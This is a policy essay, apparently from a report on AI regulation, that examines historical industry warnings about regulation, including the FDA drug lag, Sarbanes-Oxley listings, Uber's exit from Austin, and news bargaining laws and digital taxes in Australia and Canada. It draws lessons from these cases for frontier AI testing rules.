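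It is hard to say how much the amendment achieved. Hoechst's plant started regular production only in the late 1990s, long after the amendment loosened the law, so the law can't explain the whole delay. German biotechnology startups multiplied in the same years, but the federal government had begun funding regional biotechnology clusters in the mid-1990s, and investors everywhere were eager to buy technology shares. The companies were right that permits in the 1980s were slow and unpredictable, but there is much less evidence that the 1990 act, in force for only three and a half years before the amendment, was driving the industry out.

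### The drug lag

In the early 1960s thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, were born with deformed limbs because their mothers had taken a sedative called thalidomide. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective, as well as safe, before the FDA would approve it. Fewer new drugs then reached American patients, and some that British doctors already prescribed took years to arrive, a delay critics called the drug lag.

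A Swiss company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States needed the same evidence for FDA approval as an American one, so the approval requirement gave foreign companies no obvious advantage there. A separate export rule did push jobs abroad. It barred American companies from exporting a new drug that the FDA hadn't approved, even to a country whose own regulators had approved it, so a company that wanted to sell first in Europe had to make the drug there. In 1986 Congress loosened the export rule for 21 countries but left the approval standard for American patients unchanged.

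In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law had cost. Econlib reports that, by his count, companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only 16 a year in the decade after. He used the pre-1962 pattern to project how many drugs would have appeared without the law, then estimated the value of the missing ones. He concluded that consumers lost far more than they saved on useless drugs, according to an article in a journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By 1976, according to the same article, developing a drug cost $24 million, ten to twenty times as much as in the early 1960s.

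Peltzman met a hostile audience. He told Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) that the senator who questioned him at a hearing "ended up shouting". An essay from 1977 on the Cato Institute's website calls the policy world's response to studies like his "exceedingly chilly". Some of the criticism was substantial:

- The number of new drugs had started to fall from its peak before Congress acted, so a projection from the best years exaggerates the law's effect.
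- Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law until later, although the American decline was steeper. Something other than the FDA must explain part of the fall.
- A count treats all drugs alike. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products that it had approved before 1962, it found some 1,050 of them ineffective, so a share of the missing drugs would have been no loss.

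Delay could also protect patients, as it had with thalidomide. In the 1970s supporters of faster approval cited the heart drug practolol, which British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not, as an example of how FDA delays led to deaths. The manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s after it had damaged some patients' eyes. Other drugs of the same family were safer and did save lives, so this example doesn't refute the case for faster approval, but it does show why its supporters couldn't just count the drugs available in Britain but not in the United States.

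Peltzman was nevertheless right that the delay was real and harmful. Reason reported that the FDA had begun to concede a drug lag by 1976, and the president's economic report for 1975 cited his figures. The size of the harm he estimated remains in dispute. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan, who had worked in the Trump White House, found large net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, which supports Peltzman's general point that slow review does harm. A pandemic is an extreme case, though, and a month's delay matters much less for a tenth blood pressure drug.

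#### Paying for faster answers

Congress kept the 1962 standard but shortened the wait for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay the FDA to review their applications, starting at about $100,000 for a full one. The agency used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers and promised in return to decide most standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. The fees had to add to the FDA's ordinary budget, not replace it.

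The median review eventually shortened by nearly 17 months. For a company whose new drug would earn $100 million a year, that meant roughly $140 million in earlier sales, so the fee was well worth paying. By the late 1990s Americans were often getting new drugs before Europeans did. The fees weren't the only reason patients waited less, because a separate program, also from 1992, let the FDA approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit. The standard of evidence also changed. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one good trial with supporting evidence, where it had usually asked for two.

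Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline ran into safety problems more often than others. The FDA disputed the data. Critics also worry that an agency will go easy on the companies that pay for its staff. Still, this is the clearest case here of a government that accepted a warning but rejected the remedy that many of those giving the warning wanted. Peltzman objected to requiring proof of effectiveness. Congress kept that requirement and blamed the delays on a shortage of reviewers, and most of the lag went away.

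### How to tell an accurate warning from a false one

A warning about financial regulation proved much less accurate. After fraud destroyed the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required executives to vouch for their companies' accounts and auditors to check the controls behind them. Foreign companies then seemed to be choosing London's stock exchange over New York's, and two prominent reports, one written by McKinsey for New York's mayor and one of its senators, blamed American regulation. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007) tested the claim on listings from 1990 to 2005 in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?* Investors had long valued foreign companies more highly if they were also listed in New York, and they found that this premium had not fallen significantly and that a London listing had never earned one. The published version, *Has New York become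 less competitive than London in global markets?*, adds that foreign listings had also declined on London's Main Market, because there were fewer companies of the kind that list abroad. London's growth came from a lightly regulated market for small companies, most of which could not have listed in New York anyway. British ministers had meanwhile been praising their "light touch" regulation as an advantage over New York. In 2008 the government had to rescue several of the country's largest banks, including the Royal Bank of Scotland. The regulator's inquiry into that bank's failure later listed political pressure to regulate lightly and consider London's competitive position among the reasons for its weak supervision. The competitiveness appeal was mostly wrong about listing rules, and it also helped weaken bank supervision, which is a separate matter.

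The warnings that came true were mostly about rules that a rival could ignore while serving the same customers. German banks could buy from Brokat, and diabetics could use Eli Lilly's insulin, but companies that wanted what New York offered could not get it in London. *The Political Economy of Global Stock Exchange Competition* (2025) goes further, arguing that most companies can't shop around among regulators for a prestigious foreign listing at all. Some legislators wanted to make the availability of rival products a legal test. The sponsor of a 1999 bill told a U.S. Senate hearing that it would have freed American encryption for export whenever foreign products offered the same strength. Under such a rule, a company that objected to export limits would have to show that a comparable foreign product existed.

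The most useful evidence compared the behavior of customers and companies with that of a similar group that the rule didn't affect. The comparison was with British drug research for the drug lag and with London's Main Market for the listings claim, and in both cases the harm looked smaller as a result. Large dollar estimates were a poor guide to whether a warning was accurate. The software industry's basic complaint was sound even though its figures differed by a factor of hundreds, while the reports on Wall Street had careful numbers but attributed the problem to the wrong cause.

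Some complaints were also more about slowness or confusion than about the protection itself. Hoechst needed a law and officials who understood it, and drug companies were willing to pay for more reviewers. A government can resolve such complaints and keep the rule. A company that rejects faster decisions, clearer wording and better-staffed regulators, and will accept only repeal, is probably objecting to the standard. Encryption allowed no such compromise, since the export rule was meant to keep the product weak, and the Clipper chip failed because it attempted one.

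A warning can also be false at first and true a few years later, as happened with the encryption warning between 1993 and 1998. Officials who check only once will misjudge it at one time or the other. Congress addressed this in the drug law by making the fees expire every five years, so companies, patients and the FDA must review the results before each renewal. The draft Great American AI Act would force the same kind of review, because its duties and preemption would both lapse after three years.

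## What happened when internet companies threatened to withdraw their services?

An internet company can withdraw from a market overnight by changing its software, whereas a carmaker has to wind down dealers and factories. Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, in 2016, and Facebook blocked news in Australia in 2021 and in Canada in 2023. Google threatened to withdraw services in both countries but then settled. The Austin dispute concerned safety, but the others were about payments to news publishers, so they are better evidence of how companies bargain than of how they would react to an AI safety rule.

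### Uber and Lyft in Austin

In December 2015 Austin's city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint checks. Uber and Lyft ran their own background checks without fingerprints, and Lyft argued that the rule would deter part-time drivers. A committee backed by the two companies gathered signatures for a public vote on repealing the rule, and both companies vowed to stop operating if they lost, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). *Uber, Lyft set to leave Texas city over fingerprinting rule* (2016) reports that the companies spent $8.6 million on the campaign, the most expensive in the city's history.

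Voters rejected the repeal on May 7, 2016, by 56% to 44%. Turnout was about 17%, so fewer than one in ten eligible voters had voted to keep the fingerprint rule. Two days later, both companies stopped offering rides. Kokalitcheva (2016) notes in *Uber To Leave Austin Over Fingerprinting, But Will Continue Food Delivery* that Uber kept delivering meals, so it gave up only the business the rule covered.

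Uber and Lyft operated in hundreds of cities, so losing one would do them little harm. The greater risk was that a defeat in Austin might encourage other cities to require fingerprints, as Fortune's *Uber and Lyft Have Shuttered Their Services in Austin* (2016) pointed out. Houston already required them. Lyft had left Houston over its rule in 2014, but Uber had stayed, according to Mekelburg (2016). Uber could evidently run a business with fingerprint checks, so its departure from Austin looks more like a message to other cities than a response to the cost of the checks. It had also threatened to leave Houston in April 2016.

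Drivers bore much of the harm. *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016), from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes such rules, put the number without work at about 10,000. Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting soon moved in, and local entrepreneurs started a nonprofit service called RideAustin. Passengers could use these services instead, but the Greater Austin Chamber of Commerce's *Uber and Lyft back in Austin* (2017) describes a year of complaints from companies and conference visitors.

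After losing in Austin, the companies won in the state legislature. On May 29, 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100, which made the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state", Courthouse News reports. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, Texans have "less mobility and fewer safe transportation options" when such companies leave. The law requires a state permit, a $5,000 annual fee and yearly criminal record checks, but no fingerprints, Next City reports. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day, The Texas Tribune reported. RideAustin cut its fare to 99 cents a mile, one cent below Uber's and Lyft's, but closed in 2020.

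Austin kept its rule for a year, then lost the power to make one. It is unclear whether the walkout caused this. Texas Republicans generally disliked the city's regulations, and The Texas Tribune counted 41 other states with similar statewide laws, so the companies might have won without leaving. Local rules also caused a real problem. Government Technology quotes a complaint that during the walkout a passenger could ride from nearby Georgetown into Austin but not back.

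Austin's case is the closest of these to the fight over preempting state AI laws, because the companies appealed to a higher level of government after city officials refused them. But an AI developer would give up more by leaving, because a company that switched off its chatbot in California would lose about one in nine Americans as potential customers.

### Australia's first news law

Australia's competition regulator concluded that Google and Facebook had too much bargaining power over news publishers, and the government proposed a code to make them pay for news. If a platform and a publisher couldn't agree on a price, each would propose one and an arbitrator would choose between them. In August 2020 Facebook responded that it would stop Australians from sharing news (Smith 2020, *Facebook plans to block users in Australia from sharing news*). In January 2021 Google's Australian head, Mel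 Silva, told a Senate committee that the proposed code would leave the company "no real choice" but to withdraw Google Search.

Google's threat to withdraw its search engine from Australia was the larger one and the harder to believe. Google handled about 95% of Australian searches and earned several billion Australian dollars a year there, mostly from advertising next to the results. Microsoft then endorsed the code and offered its own search engine, Bing, as a substitute, promising to invest in it. Bing had less than 5% of the market. Microsoft stood to gain from Google's departure, and nobody knows whether Australians would have been happy with Bing, but the offer helped ministers answer the charge that they were about to deprive the country of search. Within two weeks Google was signing deals with the big publishers.

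Facebook had much less to lose because, by its own estimate, news made up under 4% of what people saw in their feeds. On February 18, 2021, it blocked news in Australia. The block also took down the pages of charities, health services and emergency services (The New Daily, 2024). The country was days away from its first COVID-19 vaccinations, so the block drew worldwide attention and much anger.

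The government and Facebook reached a compromise five days later. The code would apply only to platforms that the treasurer designated. Before designating one, he would now have to consider the deals it had made with publishers and give it a month's notice. Mediation would come before arbitration. Facebook restored the news, and Parliament passed the law that week.

No treasurer had designated a platform by March 2024. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), a law firm, writes that the government had used designation as a "threat" to obtain voluntary agreements. It got more than 30, worth an estimated A$200 million a year in total, according to The Nightly. That figure is uncertain because the companies kept the terms secret. Media reports cited in The Star's *Facebook owner Meta angers Australia with plan to stop paying for news* (2024) value Facebook's share at A$70 million, which would leave Google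 paying about A$130 million, far less than giving up Australian search would have cost it.

Both sides could claim success because publishers were paid and no platform had to face an arbitrator. But the arrangement lasted only as long as the companies feared designation. On March 1, 2024, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew its deals. Ministers could have designated it, but Meta had already blocked news in Canada over a similar law, so they knew it might do the same in Australia.

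### Canada's news law and Meta's lasting block

Canada's Parliament passed the Online News Act, modelled on Australia's law, in June 2023. Parliament's budget office estimated that publishers could receive C$329 million a year, according to Swinburne University's *Canada's Online News Act may let Meta and Google decide the winners* (2023). The act covered platforms that made news available, so Meta could escape it by removing news, which the company said earned it very little. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram that August. Wildfires were forcing people in western and northern Canada from their homes at the time, and the government accused Meta of endangering them. The block was still in place in 2026.

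Google also threatened to remove Canadian news links but settled in November 2023. It got a five-year exemption in return for C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, according to the Government of Canada's *Implementing the Online News Act*. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a critic of the act, wrote that the government had upended its own legislation to get this deal, but he welcomed it because the alternative was worse for everyone. The payment is less than a third of the C$329 million estimate, which assumed Meta would also pay.

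The different outcomes fit what each company had to lose. People expect a search engine to find news, so one that can't is a worse product, while Facebook works well enough without news.

A year later, Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024) at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms didn't make up for the loss, so the outlets' total engagement fell by 43%. Almost a third of local outlets had gone inactive on social media. Canadians were seeing an estimated 11 million fewer news items a day, or roughly one fewer for every four people.

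Meta suffered no comparable loss. According to Nieman Lab, an earlier study by the same group found no drop in users' engagement with Facebook. It covered posts from June to December 2023 by 987 news outlets, along with other political pages and groups. Meta (2026) reports that the number of Canadians using Facebook rose after the block. *When Journalism is Turned Off*, by Parker, Park and colleagues, found that six months into the block, about a third of Canadians still relied on Facebook or Instagram for political information. Many still came across news there through workarounds such as screenshots.

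Lost engagement doesn't necessarily mean lost revenue, since an outlet can lose thousands of likes without losing a subscriber. Meta also isn't responsible for everything that has happened to Canadian news since. In *The News Canadians Actually See*, a survey of what had replaced journalism in people's feeds, Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) also blame X, where news organizations post much less than they used to and the algorithm gives news less prominence. But local outlets that had depended on Facebook to reach readers did lose their main channel because of the law meant to help them.

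The Canadian government has been unsure whether to repeal the Online News Act. In August 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney called rescinding it "part of our thinking" (MobileSyrup, *Carney reportedly considering repealing Online News Act*). In January 2026 the heritage minister's office said it had "no intention" of changing the law, while unnamed sources described talks with Meta about restoring news (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*). The minister called the talks "very preliminary" (Global News). Repeal has become harder because publishers now receive Google's money and fear losing it.

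Meta could drop news in Canada, the regulated part of its business, and keep the rest, as AI companies have done in Europe by holding back single products. But a rule on testing a frontier model covers the model behind nearly everything a developer sells. Withdrawing that model from Canada would also quickly send customers to a competitor, unless every developer left at once. Meta did not face this risk because Canadians who missed the news had no comparable social network to join.

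### Australia makes withdrawal pointless

Australia's government came to see the freedom to withdraw news as a loophole. In December 2024 it announced a replacement for the 2021 code, the News Bargaining Incentive, and passed it on August 20, 2026. A company with a large search or social media service now owes the government 2.75% of its Australian digital advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million, whether or not it carries news (Stan 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

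According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), a deal with a large news company reduces a platform's charge by 150% of the deal's value, and a deal with a small or medium-sized company reduces it by 200%. A platform must have deals with at least eight news groups to qualify, and no single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$55 million, but it could cancel the charge by making deals worth about A$37 million with large publishers or A$27.5 million with small ones. If it made no deals, the government would collect the A$55 million and distribute it to news businesses, mostly according to how many journalists they employ. ChannelNews reports that the government expects publishers to receive A$200–250 million a year if the platforms make deals and A$350–400 million if they pay the charge.

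Blocking news no longer lets a platform avoid the charge. It would have to stop selling advertising in Australia, giving up A$100 in revenue for every A$2.75 it avoided, which would make sense only if it kept less than A$2.75 of that revenue as profit. Despite the companies' protests, the rate rose from 2.25% to 2.5% in the bill and 2.75% on the day the law passed, according to *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group. The government did narrow the base to advertising revenue after Meta complained that the draft would tax its smart glasses. The opposition then claimed credit for the higher rate in Sarah Henderson's *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, so the companies could not count on a change of government for better terms.

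Australia's law took effect on August 27, 2026, so it is too early to know whether the platforms will make deals, pay or find a way around it. An AI law could also tie its duty to sales in the country rather than to a particular feature, but the option to pay instead wouldn't work for AI testing. A government that wants money for journalism can get it from either the deals or the payments, but one that wants a model tested gains little safety if the developer pays to skip the test. The law also exempts search services that rely mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and Meta calls that exemption unfair.

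### Canada's digital services tax and Washington's help

A company that would lose too much by leaving a country can still ask its own government to step in. In June, Meta warned that Australia's news bargaining charge broke a trade agreement with the United States and could draw an American response (Constantin 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). The Trump administration had already called Australia's approach "foreign extortion". By the end of August, some Republicans wanted retaliation (Gao 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

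Canada had given in to this kind of pressure a year earlier. Its digital services tax took 3% of large internet companies' revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million, backdated to 2022. The budget office expected it to raise about C$7 billion over five years, mostly from American companies. None of these companies needed to threaten to leave, and Google instead added a 2.5% fee to the advertisements it sold in Canada.

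The first payments under Canada's digital services tax, worth about US$2 billion, were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax. Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion worth of goods a year, so a tax worth about C$1.4 billion a year was easy to give up. The dispute's high public profile did not help the government hold out, because voters had far more to lose from tariffs than from the end of a tax on companies such as Google.

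Canada's talks resumed but did not produce a settlement. Trump raised tariffs on some Canadian goods that August. In December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that Canada would have to change its streaming and news laws for the North American trade pact to survive a coming review (Smith 2025). Canada also backed away from making foreign streaming services pay for Canadian programs, a concession that The Logic lists alongside the tax.

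In August 2026, less than two hours before new tariffs on Canada were due, Trump announced a pause and a deal. Almost nothing about the deal's contents was public (Gillies, Wiseman and Kim 2026, *Trump's Canada tariff threat produces a deal with no public terms*), but Greer's office promised "digital trade alignment" (Geist 2026, *Digital Trade Alignment*). The talks then collapsed. Canada's concessions had each been followed by another demand, though it might have faced higher tariffs sooner if it had refused.

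A safety rule for frontier models would face the same pressure, because most of the companies it covered would be American and Washington could call it discriminatory. It would be easier to defend than the tax was, because it would transfer no money abroad and several American states already require much the same. Canada also sells a far larger share of its exports to the United States than the EU does, and the EU kept its duties on general-purpose models despite American complaints. According to *Culture Off the Table* (Geist 2026), the collapse of the talks suggests that even Canada, which was willing to cut compulsory payments for news and culture, was not willing to give up its power to regulate how culture reaches the public.
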